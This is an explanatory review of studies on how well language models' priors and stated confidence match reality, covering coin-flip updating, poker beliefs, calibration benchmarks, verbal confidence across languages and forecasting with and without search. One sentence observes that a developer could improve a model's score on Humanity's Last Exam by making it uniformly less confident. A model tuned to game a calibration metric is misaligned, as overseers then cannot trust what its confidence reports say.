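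Language models can also have uneven priors when there are more than two outcomes. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked how far along the alphabet a cipher had shifted each one. A random string is no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, so any preference among them comes from the prior. All three models clearly preferred some shifts, but each had different preferences. As with coins, equal probabilities are right if someone picks the shift at random, but people who write ciphers may prefer certain shifts.

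### Bad priors or bad updating?

Showing the models some flips worked better than describing the coin. With three example flips in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B came much closer to the coin's true bias. More flips reduced the error further, though some remained even after 100. Among the Pythia models, size again made little difference, and the 12-billion-parameter model mostly did worse than the smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

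Their closest look at updating used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Plain Bayesian counting gives every flip the same weight, and it did not fit the models' predictions. The fit improved when the researchers added a discount factor γ, which shrinks the old counts a and b before each new flip:

$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + \mathbf{1}\{\text{heads}\}, \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + \mathbf{1}\{\text{tails}\}$$

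When γ = 1, this is ordinary updating of a Beta prior. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The value for the base Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88.

These values of γ are far below 1. Under the discounting rule, the strength a+b settles at 1/(1−γ) no matter how many flips there are, which is about 11 flips at γ = 0.91, 8 at 0.88 and 1.4 at 0.31. After a long run of heads, a single tail would cut the predicted chance of heads to γ, which is 31% for Gemma. An observer who starts from Beta(1,1) and updates without discounting would still give heads a 98% chance after 100 heads and then a tail.

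Discounting also reduces the weight of the prior. At γ = 0.88, the initial counts shrink to 8% of their original size after 20 flips and to almost nothing after 100. If the discounting rule describes the models correctly, the heads bias can't explain the error that remains after 100 flips. Discounting older flips would be enough to cause it, because at γ = 0.88 the estimate for a fair coin has a standard error of about 13 points no matter how long the sequence is, compared with 5 points when 100 flips are weighted equally.

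Discounting older flips is consistent with Bayesian reasoning for someone who suspects that the coin's bias may change, and in this sequence it did change. But nothing in the prompt suggested a change, and a discount factor of 0.31 makes sense only if the bias changes every flip or two. Calling this a "bad prior" broadens the term to include every assumption about how coins behave, of which the initial lean towards heads is a small part.

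Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, used dice and numbers drawn from a bell curve and reached the same conclusion as Gupta and colleagues. Every discount factor they fitted was below 1. They typically attributed less than 13% of the total error to updating and the rest to a misspecified model. The share for updating is low partly because of how they defined it. They measured updating error as the distance from the best-fitting discounted observer, so misspecification includes the discounting itself and the lag that any learner would show after a sudden change.

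Later coin experiments also found errors that a bad prior is unlikely to explain. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 flips to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often overshot towards 0% or 100% when the correct answer was far from both. With a Beta prior, the posterior mean always lies between the prior mean and the observed share of heads. A model that estimates well above 75% after seeing about 75% heads, and well below 25% after seeing about 25% heads, would therefore need a different Beta prior for each coin. A single prior of another shape could produce both errors only if it put most of its weight on extremely biased coins.

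The number of flips per message also affected accuracy. With the same coin and the same correct prior, Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the smallest models, was off by an average of 26 points when each message contained one flip and 15 points when each contained ten.

Li and colleagues repeated the two-rate sequence with three instruction-tuned models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured how closely each model's next-flip prediction followed the rate in the last fifty flips, and subtracted the same measure for the first fifty. An observer who weights all flips equally would score zero. The models scored between 0.66 and 1.02, so they gave more weight to the later flips. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weight of the newest flips depended on the prompt's format. When sixteen flips were added to a record of 64, they had almost twice the correct influence if they began on a new line and no influence if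 they continued the old one. A single discount factor therefore can't describe even one model across prompts.

The heads bias is a fault in the prior. It explains much of the models' error before they see any flips, but not most of their error afterward.

### Telling a prior's mean from its strength

These experiments also don't show how strong the priors are, because a next-flip probability gives only the prior's mean, as Samanta and colleagues point out about their own test. The speed at which the model moves away from that mean indicates the prior's strength only if the model updates correctly. A quick move may mean that the prior is weak or that the model puts too much weight on recent flips.

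Li and colleagues measured strength directly. They showed models m new flips with no earlier record, varied the share of heads, and calculated S, the number of points the answer moves for each point of change in that share. For an observer whose Beta prior has strength w₀,

$$S = \frac{m}{w_0+m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_0 = \frac{m(1-S)}{S}$$

| Model | Strength from next-flip probability | Strength from stated number of heads in 100 |
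|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 flips | 887 flips |
| Qwen3-8B | about 20 flips | about 20 flips |
| Qwen3-32B | no usable reading | 7.9 flips |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not given | 6.8 flips |

The uniform prior Beta(1,1) has a strength of 2, so all of these are stronger. With a strength of 14, changing the share of heads among sixteen flips from 25% to 75% would move the answer by 27 points. With a strength of 887, the same change would move the answer by less than 1 point. Llama-3.1-8B's stated estimates hardly respond to any written-out sequence of flips, which suggests that the model fails to extract the count when it answers immediately. Its strength of 887 therefore probably doesn't reflect a strong starting belief.

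Researchers can also ask a model for a whole distribution. In a test in *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model gave Beta(1,1) when the prompt said that any bias was equally likely, and Beta(18,2) when it said that someone was very certain the coin landed heads most of the time. When the prompt said that someone was "quite confident" the coin was fair, the model gave Beta(5,5), whose middle 95% runs from 0.21 to 0.79. That looks underconfident for such a description.

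Written priors can also differ widely in strength for the same coin. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model wrote many candidate statistical models of a coin that "looks" standard. Their priors included Beta(1,1), Beta(60,60) and Beta(600,600), all centred on 50%. After the problem's 14 heads in 20 flips, these priors give a 68%, 53% and 50% chance of another head, respectively.

Researchers can also estimate a model's whole prior by basing each new question on its previous answer. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in 100. They used the answer as the coin's new chance of heads, simulated ten more flips, and repeated the process twelve times. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the distribution of answers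 eventually matches its prior. GPT-4's answers clustered near 0 and 100, suggesting a prior in which most coins almost always land on the same side.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. A model might just repeat the share of heads it sees, answering 70% after seven heads in ten flips. The simulation would eventually produce ten heads or ten tails by chance, and the answer would then stay at 100% or 0%, whatever the model believes about coins. To test for this, they started the process from different numbers of heads. GPT-4o mini's final answers depended on the starting point, as they would if it were repeating the share. Two Claude models ended up centred on 50% from every starting point, and Llama-3.1-70B settled towards low chances of heads. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so it is unclear whether its U-shaped result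 reflects a real prior.

### Newer models and reasoning

Gupta and colleagues couldn't test closed models because their method needs token probabilities. Li and colleagues tested newer and much larger models, whose errors no longer always favour heads. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were both badly overconfident about the next flip. In one prompt format, Qwen3-32B gave heads a probability of 87% to 99% after 64 flips, whatever the flips showed. Gemma-3-27B gave heads a probability close to 0% after 16 or more flips.

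Another experiment tested whether models give old evidence the right weight by showing them a record of 64 flips and then sixteen new ones. The old record should count as 64 flips, whether the prompt lists every outcome or gives only the totals. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, it counted as 20 to 53 flips when listed and 9 to 151 when given as totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

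Reasoning before answering removed most of this error. The three open models tested this way gave the record the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether it appeared as a list or as totals. They wrote down the old count, added the new flips and answered from the total, so any miscount carried through to the answer. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64 flips, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% as much weight as the list.

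*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes the same contrast in a guessing game where a simple formula gives the correct posterior. Models without reasoning missed it, while reasoning models came very close regardless of how much evidence they had seen.

### A test with poker hands

Poker adds an opponent whose bets are evidence about hidden cards. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards faces 1,225 equally likely opposing hands. If the player has no aces, six of those hands are pairs of aces, so the base rate for that pair is about 0.5% before the opponent bets.

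Ilanyan and Jain (2026), in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared each belief with a card-only reference based on counting and a strategy-aware reference that also accounts for the opponent's actions. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, where the reference gave 66%, a more than ninefold error in odds. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, the failure to allow for how common each kind of hand is.

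Beliefs formed during play reflect both the prior and later updates, so some of this gap could come from updating too much on the opponent's bets. The updates were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no correlation with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain call the pattern "belief inertia" because the beliefs were closer to the card-only reference than to the strategy-aware one. However, the difference was only 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1, and "inertia" normally implies updates that are too small. Their other description, updates of nearly fixed size whatever the evidence, fits better.

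The result covers one model from 2024 and only the beliefs it stated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives evidence that beliefs decoded from a network's internal activity can be more accurate than those the model states. The evidence comes from games, including a simplified form of poker. Llama-3.1-70B's stated 17% may therefore understate what the network's internal activity encoded about the cards.

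### From coins to real questions

A coin problem gives the likelihoods, such as a 70% chance of heads, so a model that knows Bayes' rule only has to count heads and tails. To weigh a page of drug information, a model must judge for itself how often such pages are wrong. Reasoning models do well on coins largely because they can write down a count, and a drug reference contains nothing similar to count.

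Models can have trouble even with tasks only modestly different from coin flips. Samanta and colleagues also asked their seven models to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to and to predict the viewer's next rating. The larger models identified the type more accurately, but that did not reliably improve their predictions. *Martingale Score* (2025) likewise contrasts the favourable coin results with more negative findings on updating in conversations and other natural-language settings.

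The priors themselves transfer even less. A lean towards heads probably reflects how people write about coins, and it doesn't show whether the same model is overconfident about drug doses or elections. Determining that requires testing the model on many questions with known answers.

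## Factual questions with a known answer

The usual test is a closed-book exam. A researcher asks a model hundreds of questions without any supporting material, records each answer and the model's confidence in it, and marks the answers against a key. The researcher then compares the model's mean confidence with the share of right answers.

A model's confidence in an answer is a prior only if the prompt contains no evidence. Once the researcher adds a document or search results, an error in the confidence may come from the prior, from misreading the document or from trusting it too much. Published calibration figures often mix priors with posteriors. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but that average covers six sets of questions. One set is from a reading exam that gives a passage with each question, and another supplies a short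 text and asks how likely a given answer is. A third consists of logic puzzles that contain everything needed to solve them, so confidence there concerns the model's reasoning. Only the science questions, the true-or-false trivia and an exercise on life expectancy measure what the model already believed.

### Fifteen models and one volunteer

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 four-option questions, which were written by hand and never published to keep the answers out of training data. Fifty require picturing a physical scene, fifty are multi-step calculations, and fifty ask for an exact word from a well-known text. The last fifty ask about things only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Each of 15 models took the test three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100.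 A volunteer also took it, with one minute per question and internet access.

The last column below is calculated from the accuracies. It gives the Brier score the same answers would have received if each had a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
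| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on Brier score to three decimals, but much of its score came from getting more questions right. Claude Opus 4.6's stated probabilities were a bigger improvement over giving the same probability every time. The contrast is clearer between two lower-ranked models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were about equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was twice as large, and its stated probabilities were no better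 than giving 69% every time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and writes 25%. That baseline is harsher than it sounds. A random guesser is wrong so predictably that a low score comes easily, while a model that gets half its answers right scores 0.25 unless its confidence separates the right ones from the wrong ones. Measured against the last column, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly. Its probabilities clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to which answers were right.

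Flash-Lite is also why the paper warns that newer models are not always better calibrated, since it did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and the Claude models improved with every release, Opus from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 and Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. In every family, the larger model of a generation scored better than the smaller one.

The volunteer's result is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because only one person took the test, and only once. Unlike the models, the volunteer also looked up answers, and so had good reason to know whether they were right.

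On the unknowable questions, models tended to state 25% but were right more than a quarter of the time. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident there. Some kiosk colours are presumably more common than others, and a model can use this to choose an answer without raising the probability it states. The prompt probably contributed, because it told models that 25 means a random guess among the four options. With fifty questions, a 25% success rate also has a standard error of about 6 points.

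### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues used a trivia set, BoolQ, and a science set, SciQ, both without passages. Averaged over the eleven models, confidence was nearly the same on BoolQ (92%) and SciQ (91%), but accuracy was 82% on BoolQ and 96% on SciQ. Confidence was therefore 10 points too high on BoolQ and 5 points too low on SciQ. The clearest example is OpenAI's o3, whose mean confidence was 83% on both sets, while its accuracy was 86% on one and 98% on the other.

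Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and easy questions produce underconfidence. This can happen even if people have no general tendency to overrate or underrate themselves, because difficulty directly affects accuracy, while confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy and moves less. For example, someone who is 90% confident in every answer will look overconfident by 30 points on a test where they get 60% right, and underconfident by 8 points on a test where they get 98% right.

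However, BoolQ and SciQ differ in more than difficulty. BoolQ questions have two possible answers and SciQ questions have four, and the SciQ prompt asked for a probability for every option, which may have lowered the probability given to the top option. Michael and colleagues therefore designed their age-at-death questions, called LifeEval, so that only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives the person's sex and current age, and the margin allowed for the guess varies from 1 to 20 years. US government life tables give the true probability that any guess is correct within that margin.

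When the guess had to be within 1 year of the correct answer, models gave it a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave it an 81% chance, and the true chance was 92%. The true chance rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but confidence rose by only 46.

Models differed greatly in how far they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. Michael and colleagues measured how many points of overconfidence each extra point of difficulty added, so 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six chat models averaged 0.73.

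A different measure of perceived difficulty gave a similar result. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest, their ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded.

### Where underconfidence appears

Models are most consistently underconfident on easy questions. Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on SciQ, and the exception, Llama-3.1-8B, was also the least accurate. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, since Claude Haiku 3 is also small but was underconfident on SciQ by 10 points.

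Some models are underconfident on almost every kind of question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds in ConfidenceBench. On the trivia set, where every other model was overconfident, o3 was underconfident by 3 points, and on the logic puzzles it got 97% right with 82% confidence. This tendency may help explain an earlier result: *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) reported that o3 had a much lower calibration error than its predecessors on a set of extremely hard questions. A model that lowers its confidence on everything will be better calibrated on a hard test and worse calibrated on an easy one, even if it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

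The prompt can also produce underconfidence, as the bare question did in Kim and Kang's tests of token probabilities.

### Confidence that identifies the model

If a model's confidence stays near one level whatever the question, that confidence works like a fixed prior about its own correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested this on six models, several of them recent. A 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man had each answered an exam question about happiness by hand. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state a confidence for each match. The answers are evidence about who wrote them, so these confidences are, strictly speaking, posteriors.

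| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Accuracy and mean confidence come from the version of the task with no extra context, while the correlations pool four versions. Guessing would get one in three right. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly, while three models were more confident when they were wrong. The models' average confidence differed widely, so a stated confidence of 88% was better evidence that the answer came from DeepSeek V4 than that the match was correct.

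GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but with a correlation of about zero it showed no discrimination.

Lee also asked for probabilities across all three writers instead of a single confidence level. GPT-4o's answers then had an average entropy of 1.34 bits, where higher entropy means a more spread-out distribution. With three options, the average top probability can then be at most about 62%, well below the 86% the model gave when asked for a single number. Claude Fable 5 ranked the right writer first 99% of the time but gave that writer an average probability of only 59%.

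These gaps may not generalize, because the models saw the same three texts hundreds of times. Lee also chose the texts because they defy expectations. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual. A model that correctly believed formal writers are usually older would make confident mistakes on such a set. The study is better evidence that confidence hardly varies within a model than that any of the six is overconfident by a particular amount.

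### Confidence in ordinary words

Most users see a model's confidence in phrases such as "it's definitely" or "I think it's", never as a percentage. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how often answers worded this way are wrong. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and included example answers with such phrases in the prompt. Native or fluent speakers sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their judgements sorted the Llama models' phrases.

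A strong phrase meant complete or nearly complete certainty. Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 39% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 49% of those from the 8-billion one. Comparing these errors with each model's errors on all questions shows how much the wording was worth:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
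| GPT-4o: all answers wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: all answers wrong | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: strongly worded answers wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| People relying on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers overall, so the strong wording gave some indication of accuracy. The smaller Llama model's strong wording gave almost no indication. In Mandarin, 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, but Rathi and colleagues did not measure reliance in that language.

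The choice of phrase also followed the conventions of each language. GPT-4o was about equally accurate in Japanese and Mandarin (77% and 76%), but 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak, while 80% of its Mandarin phrases were strong. A reader who took the phrases literally would conclude that the model was much more accurate in Mandarin. The proportions depend partly on the prompt, which included five examples expressing certainty and five expressing doubt. Models rarely use such phrases unless prompted to.

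The last row of the table comes from a second experiment. Groups of 45 bilingual people saw hard geography questions with the opening words of a reply and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of phrase in Japanese than in English, including hedges, so the extra hedging in Japanese protected them less than it seems to. The researchers multiplied reliance by the error rate of strongly worded answers to estimate the chance that a person relies on a strongly worded wrong answer. The estimates ranged from 7% for GPT-4o in English to 55% for the small Llama model in Japanese.

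This product assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and it combines reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions. Not all of the reliance is excessive, either. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so accepting them may be sensible when checking takes effort. But the small Llama model's strongly worded German answers were right 23% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four options.

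### Questions chosen because models fail them

Because of the hard-easy effect, the choice of questions largely determines whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. Selecting questions that models got wrong can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If such a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, about 200 will be wrong. A test built from only those 200 questions would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy.

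Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, was filtered using leading models. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question with an exact answer reached human reviewers only if several of these models had answered it incorrectly, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. The first results showed calibration errors above 80 points with accuracy below 10%. Scale Labs read these as strong evidence of confabulation, but some of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the filter. Models released later were not used in the filtering, so it distorts their results only to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the earlier models.

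The errors have fallen since. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives figures for February 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% and 46. On Scale Labs' later board, the most accurate model has 55% accuracy and an error of 39. The runner-up, at 46.5%, has an error of 20, the lowest of any model listed. Even that is large beside the errors of 7 to 9 points that the best models had in ConfidenceBench. (The two measures differ slightly, since Scale Labs averages squared gaps and takes the root, which gives large gaps more weight.)

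Wrong answer keys also inflate measured overconfidence, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the exam, released a cleaned-up version that also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. The cleanup should lower measured overconfidence, but the harder questions should raise it.

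The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on this exam as one of the six tests in its risk index for leading models. Because the exam is so hard, a developer could improve a model's score by making it less confident about everything.

### Current models that may decline to answer

For the newest models, the best closed-book figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, and records whether a model answers at all. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer does not change the score, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

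Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. It was right on about 87% of the questions it tried. In an earlier edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 was just behind with a net score of 43 and 67% right, which implies about 24% wrong. The questions have changed since then, but the newer set leaves out ones that had become too easy, so the change is unlikely to explain the improvement.

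The board's "hallucination rate" ranks models differently. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, so it declined nearly all the questions it didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57%, but this doesn't show that Claude is overconfident, because 87% of the answers it gave were right. A very low rate can also come from declining questions that the model would have got right, which is underconfidence. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, which it could reach by declining most questions. The benchmark doesn't include stated probabilities, so its results can't be used to distinguish these cases.

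### Answers already in the training data

A question with a known answer, unlike a forecast, may already be in a model's training text. A prior is supposed to include what the model learned in training, so this is not a problem in itself. But if the model has memorised a particular test, its accuracy and confidence there are a poor guide to how it will do on other questions. SciQ has been public since 2017, and memorisation may partly explain why models find it easy and are underconfident on it.

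Michael and colleagues checked LifeEval for the same problem by having Claude Sonnet 4 look for specific life-table values in the models' reasoning. Claude found strong signs of these values in 71% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in half of o3's, and in none from Claude Haiku 3 or GPT-4o. The hard-easy effect remained in the replies with no such signs. But the three models that had apparently used the tables most, which were among the best calibrated, each contributed only 35 to 45 of those replies. So their advantage over chat models may come from remembering the tables as well as from judging uncertainty better.

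Keeping questions private guards against memorised answers, but it also means outsiders can't check the answer key. Privacy may make little difference to scores in practice. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private parts of its benchmark in October 2026, the net scores correlated at 0.991, and models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions.

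## Forecasts of events and of the model's own success

Forecasts avoid one of the main problems with closed-book exams, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training data ended. But the best possible forecast is often uncertain. On 1 July 2026, nobody could tell from public information whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter, due on 13 August, would exceed 0.6%. If everything knowable that day pointed to a 70% chance, then 70% was the right forecast whatever the estimate turned out to be. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often be wrong on such questions, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a prior is bad.

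As with exam questions, a forecast is a prior only if the model makes it from the question alone. If the model first searches for news or sees a prediction market's price, its forecast is a posterior. Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast that pools what they know. Many prominent results for language models come from systems that search, see market prices or do both, so those results reveal little about priors.

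### The same questions with and without search

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models the UK growth question and 286 others. Each model forecast every question as of 1 July 2026, first without tools and then with a search tool meant to return only pages published before that date. The Brier scores below are converted from the paper's rescaled index. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.250, and answering 62%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would score 0.236.

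| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best prior, but its squared error was only about a fifth lower than that of answering 50% every time. Kimi K3's prior was no better than answering 62% every time, but Kimi gained the most from search. The gains depended mainly on how many pages a model read and were unrelated to the quality of its prior. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained little.

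Search also lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models. The ECE of the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B, rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its Brier score improved. After search, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110. With 287 questions in ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.06 by chance, so of these two figures, only Claude's is evidence of miscalibration. But ECE can't show whether Claude's forecasts were too extreme or too close to 50%.

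*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that search had a much larger effect on live questions. The system runs several agents that search for information on each question, then combines their forecasts. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions, search improved the Brier score only from 0.123 to 0.114. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, search improved the score from 0.361 to 0.100, while the market price scored 0.111. Nobody knew those outcomes yet, so the search results could not have contained them.

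The forecasts without search, which reflect the priors, scored 0.361. Moving every forecast to 50% would have improved the score to 0.250, so these forecasts were overconfident, meaning further from 50% than their accuracy justified. However, they covered only 64 markets, all of which closed within about eleven days of the first forecasts. Recent news probably matters more for such markets than for most questions.

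A market price can partly make up for a weak prior. On ForecastBench's market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.116 with neither search nor the market price, 0.103 with only the price, and 0.085 with only search (lower is better). Using the price itself as the forecast scored 0.096, so without search the system would have done better by copying the price.

Training can improve the prior itself. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training an open Qwen model on the outcomes of about 2,100 questions. In a version with no search and no market price, training cut ECE from 0.170 to 0.103. With the price visible, ECE fell from 0.099 to 0.065.

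Search doesn't always improve calibration. On factual questions, *Look It Up* (2025) found that web search raised accuracy but also raised ECE, from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5. One possible reason for the difference from forecasting is that a page about a fact often seems to settle the question, while news about an undecided event usually leaves the outcome uncertain.

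### Too extreme or too close to 50%

Platt scaling gives a way to tell the direction of an error in forecasts. It fits two numbers, a and b, to forecasts with known outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The forecasts were too extreme if the best value of a is below 1, and too close to 50% if it is above 1. The shift b corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

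*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of extreme priors. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, uses 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Five models answered "yes" or "no" without search and gave a probability.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence in own answer | Signed gap | Published ECE |
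|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | +4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | +9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | +12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 points | 0.297 |

All five models were more confident than accurate, although Claude's gap could be due to chance. When they were more than 90% confident, between 15% and 32% of their answers were wrong.

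The published ECEs probably overstate the problem. Nel asked each model for the probability of "yes", whichever answer it gave. GPT-5.2's accuracy and other scores imply that it answered "no" about 230 times, but it wrote a probability below 50% only once. For the rest, it apparently reported its confidence in "no", so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The signed gap avoids this problem because it uses confidence in the chosen answer. GPT-5.2's signed gap is close to those of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, although Nel concludes from its ECE that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

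Alur and colleagues report the opposite bias, with language models hedging, for example by answering 60% when the true probability is 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this. Changing the prompt did little to fix it. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, improved their ForecastBench score from 0.114 to 0.108. This correction turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. Undoing the hedge in their example would take a multiplier of 4.3, so typical hedging must be milder.

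However, they tested the correction on averages of ten forecasts made after search, and averaging can itself cause hedging. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each should then answer 80%, so their average is also 80%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Ten runs of the same model share much of their evidence, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, show a similar pattern. The multiplier that most improved their median forecast was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. Much of the hedging may therefore come from combining forecasts rather than from how developers train language models.

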